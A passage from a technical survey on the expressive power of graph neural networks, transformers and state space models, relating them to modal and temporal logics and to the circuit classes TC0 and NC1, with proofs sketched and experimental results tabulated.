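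A ReLU network with two layers shows why. Each child computes a piecewise-linear function of kᵢ, which is a straight line beyond its last bend. The root then adds the results, so for large numbers its value depends only on m and the sum of the kᵢ. If all bends lie below 1001, the network cannot distinguish {{1001, 1003}} from {{1002, 1002}}. With more layers, the value can also depend on squares and higher powers, but the degree is bounded for a fixed network and a fixed number of layers. Khalife and Basu then use the pigeonhole principle to show that among enough multisets, two different ones must agree on every quantity that the polynomials depend on.

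With sigmoid activation, a single unit whose weights are all 1 separates every such pair in two layers. The root's value depends on a sum of sigmoids of whole numbers, and the Lindemann-Weierstrass theorem implies that different multisets give different sums. This separation requires exact real arithmetic.

ReLU is better than sigmoid for deciding formulas, because the compiled network relies on false subformulas having the value 0 exactly, and a sigmoid never reaches 0. If a sigmoid gives 0.01 for "false", then 300 neighbours that fail a condition add up to 3, more than the total from two neighbours that satisfy it. Grohe had asked whether another construction could avoid this problem. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto proved in 2024 that for sigmoid, tanh and many similar functions, some formulas of graded modal logic have no single network that decides them on all graphs. For those formulas, the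 number of parameters has to grow with the largest number of neighbours a node has, although logarithmic growth can be enough.

*How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sum network can decide whether a node has an even number of neighbours if its combination function can be any continuous function, but not if that function must be a ReLU network. For example, the continuous function (1 + cos πn)/2 is 1 when the number of neighbours n is even and 0 when n is odd.

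### The aggregation function

Several groups have matched other ways of aggregating messages to corresponding logics. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga, 2025) studies bounded aggregation, which counts equal messages only up to some limit. In the table below, modal logic means graded modal logic with "at least one neighbour" as its only quantifier.

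| Aggregation over neighbours | Information from the rest of the graph | Matching logic | What the match covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | None | Modal logic | All properties |
| Mean | None | Modal logic | First-order properties |
| Sum | None | Graded modal logic | First-order properties |
| Bounded | None | Graded modal logic | All properties |
| Bounded | Bounded readout | Graded modal logic with global counting | All properties |
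| Bounded | Bounded aggregation over non-neighbours | C^2 | All properties |

The last two rows differ because a bounded readout cannot detect, for example, that a node has exactly k non-neighbours. In a large graph, the total number of nodes and the number of neighbours may both exceed the limit, so the network cannot find the number of non-neighbours by subtraction. A separate aggregation over non-neighbours gives this count directly.

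The result for the mean is due to Moritz Schönherr and Carsten Lutz. A mean network can also decide properties outside first-order logic, such as "more than half of the neighbours are red". *The Polynomial Counting Capabilities of Message Passing Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related logic, ratio modal logic, which expresses such proportions.

In *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026) start from a network's behaviour instead of its architecture. They consider networks whose yes answer at a node always stays yes when the graph is enlarged without adding edges between the old nodes. They prove that these networks correspond to existential graded modal logic, which can require neighbours to exist but cannot forbid them. The first half of the compiled formula, "at least two neighbours are red", has this form, but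 the second half, "none is blue", does not, because adding a blue neighbour makes it false.

### Separating every pair and deciding every property

For graphs with at most n nodes and a given set of labels, a GNN can decide any property that never differs between nodes with the same colour under colour refinement. There are finitely many such graphs, and some GNN gives different vectors to all nodes in them that colour refinement tells apart. A final feedforward network can then assign any answer to each vector. But this construction gives a new network for each n, and there may be no single network that works for every n.

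Two formalisms can separate the same pairs of graphs but decide different properties. C^2 and GNNs with readout can separate the same pairs of undirected graphs, yet one network can decide whether a graph is one of Hauke and Wałęga's encoded linear orders, which no C^2 formula can do. Hauke and Wałęga show that C^2 could express this property if its formulas could be infinitely long. Such a formula could include a separate condition for every possible number of neighbours.

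Stars illustrate the gap for a single network. A star is a graph in which one central node has n neighbours and there are no other edges. If all nodes start with the value 1, one layer of summation gives the central node the value n, so one network separates the centres of any two stars of different sizes. Suppose instead that a ReLU network of any fixed depth processes the star and answers yes if its final value at the centre is above some threshold. Each layer adds, multiplies by n when it sums over the neighbours, and applies a function with finitely many linear pieces. Once n is large enough, the final value is therefore a single polynomial in n. This polynomial eventually stays on one side of the threshold, so the network gives the same answer for all sufficiently large stars.

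The network's answer is then the same for all sufficiently large stars. The network can decide whether the centre has at least 50 neighbours, but not whether the number of neighbours is even, a multiple of ten or prime, although its first layer computes that number exactly.

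## Fixed-precision transformers and two-variable logic on strings

A GNN can count a node's neighbours exactly by summation, but soft attention cannot count a string's symbols in this way if the transformer stores every number in a fixed number of bits. Suppose an attention head gives all n earlier positions the same score, and the vectors it averages hold 1 at every a and 0 at every other symbol. In exact arithmetic the head returns k/n, where k is the number of a's among those positions. Across strings of all lengths, this fraction can take infinitely many values, but a 16-bit number can take at most 65,536, so many different proportions of a's must give the same result.

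Lin and Barceló (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, distinguish this fixed-precision model from models whose number of bits grows with input length. The latter can count, and different logics describe them.

### What rounding does to attention

Attention involves two sums. The denominator adds up the exponentials of the scores, and the output is a weighted sum of the vectors. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, start from the fact that the weights add up to at most 1. If the smallest positive number the format can represent is 1/1000, at most 1,000 weights can be above zero. When more than 1,000 positions share the attention equally, every weight rounds to 0 and the head returns 0.

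Arithmetic on actual hardware can behave differently. In 16-bit floating-point numbers, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so a denominator that grows by 1 at a time stops there, and the weights stay at 1/2,048 instead of vanishing. The order of addition also matters. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, using a coarse format that has no 9: (1 + 4) + 5 is 10, but 1 + (4 + 5) is 8. They therefore add numbers in increasing order. Any sum then depends only on how often each number occurs, up to some bound beyond which further copies change nothing. Under either treatment, attention can count only up to a fixed threshold.

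### The logic LTL[P]

Li and Cotterell study transformers with fixed precision, soft attention and no position encoding. The causal mask is strict, so each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself, although its own vector is still added to the result. The transformer reads a string followed by an end marker, and accepts or rejects the string based on the vector at that marker. Li and Cotterell prove that these transformers recognise exactly the languages, or sets of strings, that LTL[P] defines. The result is uniform, meaning that a single transformer handles strings of every length.

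A formula of LTL[P] is true or false at each position of a string. The formula a is true at a position if the letter there is a. "And", "or" and "not" work as usual, and Pφ means that φ is true at some earlier position. To apply a formula to a whole string, we evaluate it at the position just after the last letter.

"An a, later a b, later a c" is then P(c ∧ P(b ∧ Pa)). The equivalent first-order sentence is

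∃x ( C(x) ∧ ∃y<x ( B(y) ∧ ∃x<y A(x) ) ).

The formula mentions three positions but reuses x, so it needs only two variables. In general, LTL[P] has the same power as first-order logic with two variables in which each new position must lie before the current one.

"An a immediately followed by b" is different. The natural first-order sentence is

∃x ∃y ( A(x) ∧ B(y) ∧ x < y ∧ ¬∃z ( x < z ∧ z < y ) ),

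which needs a third variable for the positions in between. If the alphabet contains only a and b, two variables are enough after all, because any string with an a and a later b must switch directly from a to b somewhere. With a third symbol c, no formula of LTL[P] defines the property.

The proof uses a game between two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, on the strings (ac)^K ab and (ac)^K b, where (ac)^K means K copies of ac. Only the first string contains ab. Each string has one marker, which starts just past the end. In each round, Spoiler moves one marker to an earlier position, and Duplicator must move the other marker to an earlier position with the same symbol. If Duplicator can reply in all K rounds, no formula with at most K nested P's separates the strings.

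Duplicator makes sure that, with r rounds left, the markers either have identical strings before them or each have at least r complete copies of ac before them. If Spoiler moves close to the start of one string, Duplicator moves to the same place in the other. Otherwise, Duplicator finds the same symbol with at least r − 1 copies of ac still before it. Li and Cotterell prove a general version of this argument for strings u(st)^K sv and u(st)^K v. No formula defines the property, since every formula has finite depth.

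LTL[P], and therefore these transformers, can still separate any two different strings, because for each string some formula is true of that string alone. However, a single transformer cannot always separate every pair in an infinite family. For each K, some transformer separates (ac)^K ab from (ac)^K b, but no single transformer does so for every K.

Finite automata give a quicker test of whether a language is in LTL[P]. An automaton reads a string symbol by symbol and moves between finitely many states. A language is in LTL[P] exactly when its smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left. An automaton that looks for ab fails this test because it needs a state for "the last symbol was a", which it leaves on reading c and returns to on reading another a. The test also excludes "ends with b" and the language (ab)\*, the repetitions of ab. It admits "starts with b", because the first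 symbol determines whether a string is in the language.

### From networks to formulas and back

To turn a transformer into a formula, Li and Cotterell go through it layer by layer. For every coordinate of the vectors and every number the format allows, they write a formula that is true at exactly those positions where the coordinate has that value. In the first layer, the formula lists the symbols whose encoding has that value. A feedforward step has only finitely many possible inputs, so a finite table of cases describes it. The sums in attention require counting up to a threshold, which two variables can do. For example,

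∃y<x ( φ(y) ∧ ∃x<y φ(x) )

means that at least two earlier positions satisfy φ. Higher thresholds need deeper nesting but no more variables.

In the opposite direction, a transformer can compute a formula by giving each subformula its own coordinate, as in the GNN that computes a formula of graded modal logic. The difficult case is Pψ. A head can attend equally to all earlier positions where ψ is true, and Pψ is true if the result is positive. But if too many positions satisfy ψ, the weights round to 0 and the head outputs 0, as if there were none.

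A second layer repairs this. The table shows an extreme case in which attention can cover only one position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First attempt at Pψ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ψ and first attempt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is there an earlier 1 in the row above? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First attempt or row above | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first attempt fails at positions 4 and 5, which have two earlier positions that satisfy ψ. The third row contains a 1 only where ψ holds and the first attempt still worked, so it never has more 1s than attention can cover, and the second layer can search it reliably. The last row is correct at every position, and the same two layers work for any attention span and any string length.

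### Training on twelve languages

Li and Cotterell trained transformers with five layers and vectors of dimension 64 on twelve languages, five inside LTL[P] and seven outside. Training strings had up to 40 symbols and test strings had 41 to 500. Each language had 15 runs, with five random seeds and three learning rates, and the criterion for success was 100% accuracy in at least one run. The transformers met it on all five languages in LTL[P] and on none of the other seven. The table gives six of the results:

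| Language | In LTL[P]? | Best run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An a, later a b | Yes | 100% | 98.3% |
| An a immediately followed by b | No | 62.1% | 57.9% |
| Starts with b | Yes | 100% | 99.4% |
| Ends with b | No | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Repetitions of ab | No | 87.7% | 71.5% |
| Even number of b's | No | 52.1% | 50.6% |

An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, reached 100% on all twelve languages in its best run, so the training data contained enough information to learn them.

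The pattern matches the theorem, but rounding does not explain the failures. The networks used 32-bit numbers, and at 500 symbols attention could still cover all earlier positions without any weight rounding to 0. The theorem rules out a network that is correct at every length, but it does not determine what a network can do up to length 500. The failures within that range concern how well trained networks generalise to longer strings.

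### Masks and ties

A strict mask prevents each position from attending to itself. Most language models allow this, and Li and Cotterell prove that allowing it makes the transformers they study weaker. In a string that starts with bb, if positions can attend to themselves and there is no start marker, the first two b's get identical vectors in every layer, because an average over one b equals an average over two. With a strict mask, the first b has nothing to attend to, which distinguishes it from the second. In training, the strict version reached 100% on the language of strings that start with bb in its best run, and the other version reached 95.8%.

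Ahvonen and colleagues study encoder–decoder transformers without position encodings. The encoder reads the input without a mask, so it ignores the order of the symbols, and the decoder generates the output. Whether such a transformer accepts an input depends only on how often each symbol occurs in it, up to some bound. It can recognise inputs with exactly five a's, but not inputs in which a b appears somewhere after an a.

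Hard attention that reads a single position needs a rule for ties. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves the result in its title for transformers with strict masks, no position encoding, and ties going to the rightmost position. Star-free languages are those we can build from single symbols and the empty string by union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. They are also exactly the languages definable in first-order logic with the order <.

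Repetitions of ab form a star-free language, because over the alphabet a, b they are the strings that do not start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The even-length strings of a's do not form a star-free language. The theorem holds even when the transformer computes with exact real numbers, because each head copies information from one position at a time, so a fixed number of layers can produce only finitely many different vectors.

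If all earlier positions tie, a rightmost head reads the position immediately before the current one. When the current symbol is b, it can detect the substring ab by checking whether the previous symbol is a. A leftmost head would instead read the first symbol of the string. More generally, the leftmost position that satisfies ψ is the same for every later position, and P(ψ ∧ ¬Pψ ∧ φ) expresses that φ is true there. For the rightmost such position, the logic needs another operator, "since", which can express that φ and ψ were both true at some earlier position and that ψ has been false since then.

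In *Unique Hard Attention*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) use this difference to prove that leftmost hard attention recognises exactly the languages of LTL[P]. It therefore has the same power as fixed-precision soft attention. Average hard attention, which divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, also has this power. Jerad and colleagues suggest that this equivalence explains why trained transformers struggle with a task that requires finding the rightmost "write" instruction, because the symbol after each "read" must repeat the one after the latest "write".

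### Attention to the previous position

Local attention limits a head to a window of the last k positions. Engineers introduced it to save computation, but Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, show that it can also add power. A window of one corresponds to the operator Y, where Yφ means that φ is true at the previous position. A transformer with both global heads and window-one heads recognises exactly the languages of LTL[P, Y], which include "an a immediately followed by b":

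P( b ∧ Ya ).

If a transformer has only local heads, its output depends only on a bounded number of symbols at the end of the string, so it can recognise "ends with b" but not "starts with b". Transformers with both kinds of heads still cannot recognise every star-free language. For example, they cannot recognise the set of balanced strings of brackets nested at most two deep, which transformers with rightmost hard attention can.

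Without position encodings, larger windows make a transformer less expressive. The output of a head with window two does not depend on the order of the two symbols in its window. In a long string abab…, every position far enough from the start has one a and one b in its window, so in each layer all the a's there share one vector and all the b's share another. The end marker also has one a and one b in its window, whichever came last. So no transformer with only window-two heads can recognise "ends with a". However, heads with window one may need k layers to reach as far back as a single head with window k.

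Trained transformers that combined global and window-one heads were perfect up to length 500 on all six test languages in LTL[P, Y] and failed on the two outside it. Li and Cotterell also trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Replacing half of the global heads with window-one heads lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by 11.5 to 69.7 points, depending on the position encoding. They treat this small experiment as a sanity check, so it is weak evidence about large models.

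### Rotary encodings

Most current language models use rotary position encodings, which rotate the vectors Q xᵢ and K xⱼ by angles proportional to their positions, so the score depends on the distance i − j. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) find in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* that the effect on the class of languages a transformer can recognize depends on whether the rotations repeat.

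If every rotation repeats after a whole number of positions, soft-attention transformers recognise exactly the languages of LTL[P, MOD], which adds statements such as "the position is even" to LTL[P]. This logic can define the set of even-length strings of a's, a language that is not star-free. It can also define repetitions of ab, since the a's are at odd positions and the b's at even ones. It cannot define "an a immediately followed by a b" over an alphabet of three symbols, because the pair can start at any position. Nor can it define "an even number of b's", because the added statements are about positions, not how many times a symbol occurs.

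Conventional rotary encodings never repeat exactly, because one of their components turns by one radian per position and a full circle is 2π radians. A head can use this component to find the previous position by giving position j a score proportional to cos(i − 1 − j), which is largest at j = i − 1. On long strings, however, other positions score almost as high. The cosine of 44 is about 0.9998, and the cosine of 710 differs from 1 by less than 2 × 10⁻⁹, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Jerad and colleagues therefore prove only that transformers with these encodings can express everything that LTL[P, Y] can up to a length that depends on the precision, provided that some coordinates remain unrotated.

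In the experiments, again with tests up to length 500, networks with repeating rotations learned both even length and repetitions of ab perfectly, while networks with conventional rotations learned neither at any of the tested settings. Repeating sinusoidal encodings are in theory as powerful as repeating rotations, but networks trained with them scored only 50% on both languages.

Conventional rotations also worsened performance on longer strings. On "starts with a", networks without position encoding were perfect up to length 470 on average, compared with 147 to 403 for networks with conventional rotations. On "an a immediately followed by b", the averages were 93 without position encoding and 46 to 62 with conventional rotations. The networks with conventional rotations rotated every coordinate, whereas the theorem assumes that some are unrotated.

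### State space models

State space models are an alternative to transformers that read a string from left to right and keep a running vector h:

hₜ = G(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + u(xₜ).

Here G(xₜ) is a matrix called the gate. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) uses the same logics to compare two common designs at fixed precision.

In the first design, the gate depends on the current symbol and has no negative entries. It is also diagonal, so each coordinate of h evolves separately. These models can recognise every star-free language. Even a single coordinate can track a property that LTL[P] cannot express. For example, if the gate is 1 at b and 0 at a and c, and u is 1 at a and 0 otherwise, the coordinate is 1 exactly when there has been an a since the last c.

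These models cannot recognise even-length strings of a's. When the same symbol repeats, each coordinate in the first layer can only keep rising, keep falling or stay the same. Each coordinate has finitely many possible values, so it must eventually stop changing, and the same argument then applies to the next layer.

In the second design, the gate is the same matrix at every step but need not be diagonal. A matrix that moves each coordinate to the next place in a cycle of length m counts positions modulo m. These models can therefore decide whether a string has even length, along with everything else in LTL[P, Y, MOD]. Alsmann and colleagues conjecture that the models cannot express "since". Models that combine both types of layer can recognize at least every regular language in AC0, the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates can solve.

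The next table compares the models. "Exactly" marks a full description and "at least" a lower bound. All rows assume fixed precision except those for rightmost hard attention, and all transformers have strict causal masks except the encoder in the encoder–decoder row. The last two columns show whether the model can recognise, respectively, strings over three symbols that contain an a immediately followed by b, and even-length strings of a's.

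| Model | Position encoding | Languages | ab | Even length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, average hard or leftmost hard attention | None | Exactly LTL[P] | No | No |
| Rightmost hard attention | None | Exactly star-free | Yes | No |
| Rightmost hard attention | Repeating sinusoidal | Exactly regular in AC0 | Yes | Yes |
| Soft attention, window one only | None | Exactly LTL[Y] | No | No |
| Soft attention, global and window one | None | Exactly LTL[P, Y] | Yes | No |
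| Soft attention | Repeating rotary | Exactly LTL[P, MOD] | No | Yes |
| Soft attention | Conventional rotary | At least LTL[P, Y], up to a bounded length | Up to that length | No result for all lengths |
| Encoder–decoder, soft attention | None | Exactly star-free languages that ignore order | No | No |
| State space model, diagonal gate | None | At least star-free | Yes | No |
| State space model, constant gate | None | At least LTL[P, Y, MOD] | Yes | Yes |

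### Generating strings instead of classifying them

All these results concern networks that read a whole string and then accept or reject it. A language model instead predicts the next symbol after each prefix. Li and Cotterell (2025) show that formulas of LTL[P] also describe each of these predictions. But Yang, Svete and colleagues prove in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) that fixed-precision soft-attention transformers are strictly more powerful as generators than as classifiers.

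A classifier of this kind cannot, for example, recognise the strings over a, b and c in which no a is immediately followed by b, because reversing its answers would give a classifier for the strings that contain ab, which is also impossible. A generator can produce this language without any attention by giving b probability zero whenever the current symbol is a. It only has to rule out one forbidden pair at each prediction, while the classifier has to check every pair in a single pass. For rightmost hard attention, Yang and colleagues find that the languages a transformer can generate are the same as those it can recognise.

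## Transformers that count, and the limits set by circuits

If a transformer rounds every number to a fixed number of bits, its attention can count only up to some threshold. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) studies transformers that round everything except the sums inside attention, which they compute exactly before rounding the result. These transformers can compare counts of any size, and what they can recognise depends on how many layers they have.

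### Comparing counts with an average

An attention head that gives every position the same score returns the average of the values it reads. If the value is 1 at every a, −1 at every b and 0 at a marker in front of the string, the average is positive exactly when the string has more a's than b's. On abaab, for example, the average over the six positions is (3 − 2)/6 = 1/6.

On a long string the average may be too small to store. Yang and colleagues therefore round down, and choose the values so that "yes" and "no" fall on different sides of the boundary at zero. For "more a's than b's", the start marker gets the value −1. On a string of n symbols the average is then

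(number of a's − number of b's − 1) / (n + 1),

which is at least 0 if there are more a's than b's and negative otherwise. The table shows two strings of a million symbols in a format that stores only multiples of 1/256:

| a's | b's | Exact average | After rounding down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,001 | 499,999 | 1/1,000,001 | 0 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | −1/1,000,001 | −1/256 |

A feedforward network can tell 0 from −1/256, however long the string is. Rounding to the nearest multiple would give 0 in both cases.

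The start marker also lets the head compare a count with a fixed number, because the marker occurs exactly once in every string. With the value 1 at every a, −5 at the marker and 0 everywhere else, the average is at least 0 exactly when there are at least five a's. Without a marker, a plain average depends only on the proportions of the symbols, so it is the same for ab and aabb. For this reason, encoder–decoder transformers with arbitrary precision and no position encodings can recognise inputs with more a's than b's but not inputs with exactly five a's. Ahvonen and colleagues find the reverse for floating-point numbers.

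### Temporal logic with counting

The matching logic is temporal logic with counting, or TL[#]. It has formulas, which are true or false at a position, and terms, which stand for whole numbers. The term #[φ] is the number of positions, up to and including the current one, where φ is true. Formulas can compare sums of these terms, as in #[b] < #[a], and can be combined with "not" and "and". A string satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the string's last position. TL[#] can express the operator P from LTL[P] by testing whether a count is at least one or two.

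C-RASP is the same logic in the form of a programming language. Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced it in 2024 as a variant of RASP, a language whose operations imitate transformer layers. Each line of a program computes one value for every position. The following program checks whether brackets balance, here on the string)(:

| Line | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = number of opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
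| R = number of closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| V = (L < R) | false | false | true | false |
| N = number of positions so far where V is true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept = (L = R and N = 0) | false | true | false | false |

At the end L and R are equal, but N records that a closing bracket came too early. The depth of a formula or program is the largest number of counts nested inside one another. N counts positions that satisfy a comparison of other counts, so this program has depth 2.

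Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer with k layers can recognise a language exactly when some formula of TL[#] with depth at most k defines it. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Attention is soft, and each position reads itself and all earlier positions.
- There are no position encodings, but a start marker precedes the string.
- The transformer rounds every number to a fixed number of bits, including each exponential and its product with a value. Only the two sums over positions in each head, and their quotient, stay exact until the head rounds its result.

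The weights do not depend on string length. But the exact sums need more bits as strings get longer, so the model lies between fixed and logarithmic precision.

As in the proof for LTL[P], the translation from transformer to formula relies on each vector having finitely many possible values. The formula treats each value of Q xᵢ as a separate case, and within a case every summand in the head has finitely many possible values. The numerator A and the denominator B are therefore each a weighted sum of counts. The formula can then compute the binary digits of A/B by comparisons. For positive A and B, A/B is at least 1/2 exactly when 2A ≥ B, and similar comparisons give the other digits. None of these steps nests one count inside another, so each layer adds only one level of depth.

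### Why depth k fails on k + 1 blocks

The languages that separate the depths are simple. Lₖ contains the strings of k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a. For example, aabba is in L₃ and abab is in L₄.

Depth k is enough to recognize Lₖ. For instance, a string is in L₃ if it contains the subsequence aba but not the subsequence bab. Checking for either subsequence takes three nested counts.

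No formula of depth 1 defines L₂. Such a formula depends only on how many times each symbol occurs and which symbol comes last. The strings aabb and abab are the same in both respects, but only aabb is in L₂.

For L₃ and depth 2, consider a formula whose inner comparisons are "at least one b so far" and "at least as many a's as b's so far". Compare these two strings, in which a¹⁰ means ten a's:

a¹⁰ bb · bbaa · a  and  a¹⁰ bb · aabb · a.

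The first string has three blocks and the second has five. Both inner comparisons are true throughout the middle part of both strings, so they do not distinguish the order of the symbols there. The middle part can affect an outer count only through its number of a's and b's, which is two of each in both strings. The strings are identical outside the middle part, so all outer counts agree and the formula gives both strings the same answer.

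Other inner comparisons require other strings, but suitable strings always exist. We can draw a string as a path on a grid that moves right for each a and up for each b. An inner comparison such as 2 · #[a] ≤ 3 · #[b] divides the grid along a straight line. In a tall grid, we can choose a wide strip along the top, above all the horizontal lines. If the strip is wide enough, each sloping line crosses at most a third of it, so the left or right third is free of that line. Repeating this for every line leaves a rectangle that no line crosses, so every inner comparison has a constant truth value inside it.

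If we fix the path before and after the rectangle, the formula loses one level of depth on the strings that remain. Yang and colleagues repeat this step until only one level is left, and each repetition adds one block to the fixed beginning. For a formula of depth k, the remaining strings start with k fixed blocks, followed by a part where the order of the symbols doesn't affect the formula's value. The formula therefore has the same value on some string with k + 1 blocks and some string with k + 3.

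Formulas that can also count later positions need less depth, because they can find the middle block and check both sides of it. Their minimum depth for 2k + 1 blocks is k + 1. The original hierarchy also holds with sinusoidal encodings, rotary encodings and ALiBi (which lowers the scores of distant positions), although the proof uses a different family of languages. The hierarchy doesn't require weights that depend on the length of the string, as two earlier theorems about depth and soft attention did, or an unproved conjecture, which one of them also relied on.

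### Predicting the next symbol

For the languages Lₖ, a transformer needs less depth to predict the next symbol than to classify whole strings. In the prediction task, the transformer reads a string from Lₖ and outputs, at each position, the set of symbols that could come next, including the end of the string.

For L₄, the string may end only when it has reached its fourth block. The transformer doesn't have to check that the string starts with a or that there is no fifth block, because every input comes from L₄. It only has to evaluate

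b ∧ #[ a ∧ #[b] ≥ 1 ] ≥ 1,

which means that the current symbol is b and that there is an earlier a with a b before it. This formula has depth 2, whereas classification needs depth 4. The first block needs no check, and the current symbol identifies the last one. In general, k layers are enough to predict symbols in Lₖ₊₂ but not in Lₖ₊₃. As classifiers, transformers with k layers can recognise Lₖ but not Lₖ₊₁.

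Yang, Svete and colleagues attribute the gain to operators that a logic lacks. To match a generator, a classifier must check that the generator would have allowed each symbol, given the symbols before it. This takes one operator for "at the previous position" and another for "at all earlier positions". TL[#] lacks the first, so its formulas can do more as predictors than as classifiers of the same depth.

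Transformers gain only limited extra power from generating strings instead of classifying them. With fully fixed precision, a soft-attention transformer can generate the repetitions of ab, though it can't recognise them as a classifier. It can neither generate nor recognise the repetitions of aab, because telling aab from aaab requires looking back two positions, and switching from classification to generation provides only one.

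Yang and colleagues tested the hierarchy on the prediction task with transformers of one to ten layers and no position encodings. For each language they trained on 800 strings of 201 to 250 symbols and tested on strings of up to 400. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right at every position of the string. The table compares the smallest number of layers that the theorem allows with one layer fewer:

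| Language | Layers needed in theory | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₄ | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| L₅ | 3 | 51% | 100% |
| L₆ | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| L₇ | 5 | 49% | 100% |
| L₈ | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| L₉ | 7 | 66% | 95% |
| L₁₀ | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| L₁₁ | 9 | 31% | 96% |
| L₁₂ | 10 | 27% | 62% |

Accuracy rises at the predicted depth in every row. The results fit the prediction less closely for the longer languages, where a network with one layer too few can still get three out of four strings right, and ten layers reach only 62% on L₁₂. The researchers left out position encodings because they expected that with them the negative results would show up only on extremely long inputs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how many blocks a deployed language model can track.

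### Majority logic and TC0

A wider bound covers transformers with position encodings and logarithmic precision, meaning that the bits of precision grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Twenty bits are enough to number every position in a string of a million symbols, so this assumption is close to practice at current lengths.

The bound comes from TC0 circuits, which extend AC0 circuits with majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and adding constant inputs lets it test for any threshold. For example, a majority gate with four inputs and a fifth that is always 1 tests whether at least two of the four are 1. A circuit can test every threshold in parallel to find the exact count, and therefore whether the count is even. Majority gates can also add n numbers of logarithmic length in constant depth.

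Soft-attention transformers with logarithmic precision recognise only languages in TC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the standard argument, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and then connects the circuits. Because the transformer has a fixed number of layers, the depth of the whole circuit stays constant.

The bound can also be stated in logic. The majority quantifier M means "for more than half of the positions", so over the alphabet a, b the sentence Mx A(x) means that there are more a's than b's. First-order logic with this quantifier and a relation BIT, which gives the binary digits of positions, defines exactly the languages in uniform TC0, the version of TC0 in which a simple procedure generates the circuit for each length. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal translated transformers with logarithmic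 precision into first-order logic with majority. The same year, David Chiang, Peter Cholak and Anand Pillay used a different extension of first-order logic to place fixed-precision transformers in uniform TC0, and Chiang later extended the result to logarithmic precision.

Weaker transformers stay within AC0. These include transformers with soft attention if every number has a fixed number of bits, and transformers with unique hard attention, which reads a single position. Lin and Barceló explain why this holds for unique hard attention. On strings of length n, such a transformer starts with at most about n different vectors. Each layer combines two existing vectors, so there are at most about n² after one layer and n⁴ after two. With a fixed number of layers the number stays polynomial, and a circuit can look up every combination in a table. Majority, the problem of deciding whether a string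 has more a's than b's, is provably outside AC0, so no transformer with unique hard attention can solve it, whatever position encodings it uses.

Transformers with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0 if the dimension of their vectors may grow polynomially with the length of the input. The TC0 bound is tight in this sense, but the result relies on wider networks for longer inputs, so it doesn't describe what one network with vectors of fixed dimension can do.

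### Composing permutations of five elements

Suppose five cups stand in a row and we must decide whether a list of rearrangements returns every cup to its original place. A finite automaton can do this by tracking the current arrangement, since only 120 are possible. For transformers, this is the standard example of a task that seems to need many sequential steps.

The task belongs to NC1, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates with polynomial size and logarithmic depth. A circuit for this task combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one remains. For 1,024 rearrangements this takes ten rounds, and each combination needs a small circuit of fixed size.

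In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that the task is also complete for NC1, which means that a simple translation turns every problem in NC1 into it. The translation represents "false" by the permutation that changes nothing and "true" by a permutation that moves all five elements in a cycle. For "and", take these two cycles:

σ: 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1  and  τ: 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1.

Applying σ, then τ, then the inverse of σ, then the inverse of τ gives the cycle 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1, which again stands for "true". If either input is false, we replace its permutation and that permutation's inverse with the identity, which changes nothing. The other permutation then cancels with its own inverse, and the result is "false". Relabelling the elements turns any such cycle into any other, so we can repeat the step. Each nested "and" makes the list about four times as long, and with logarithmic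 depth the final length is still polynomial. With four or fewer elements, no such pair of cycles lets us repeat the step, and the composition problem lies in TC0.

If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer with logarithmic precision can compose permutations of five elements for lists of every length. If one could, the task would be in TC0, and so would every other problem in NC1, making the two classes equal. Under the same assumption, some finite automata recognise languages that these transformers cannot.

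A transformer with a fixed number of layers can still combine a long list of rearrangements. If its position encodings let a head attend to the position 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places back, each layer can double the number of rearrangements combined at a position. Twenty layers are then enough in principle for a list of more than a million, so the limit does not rule out a correct answer within current context lengths.

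### Whether TC0 differs from NC1

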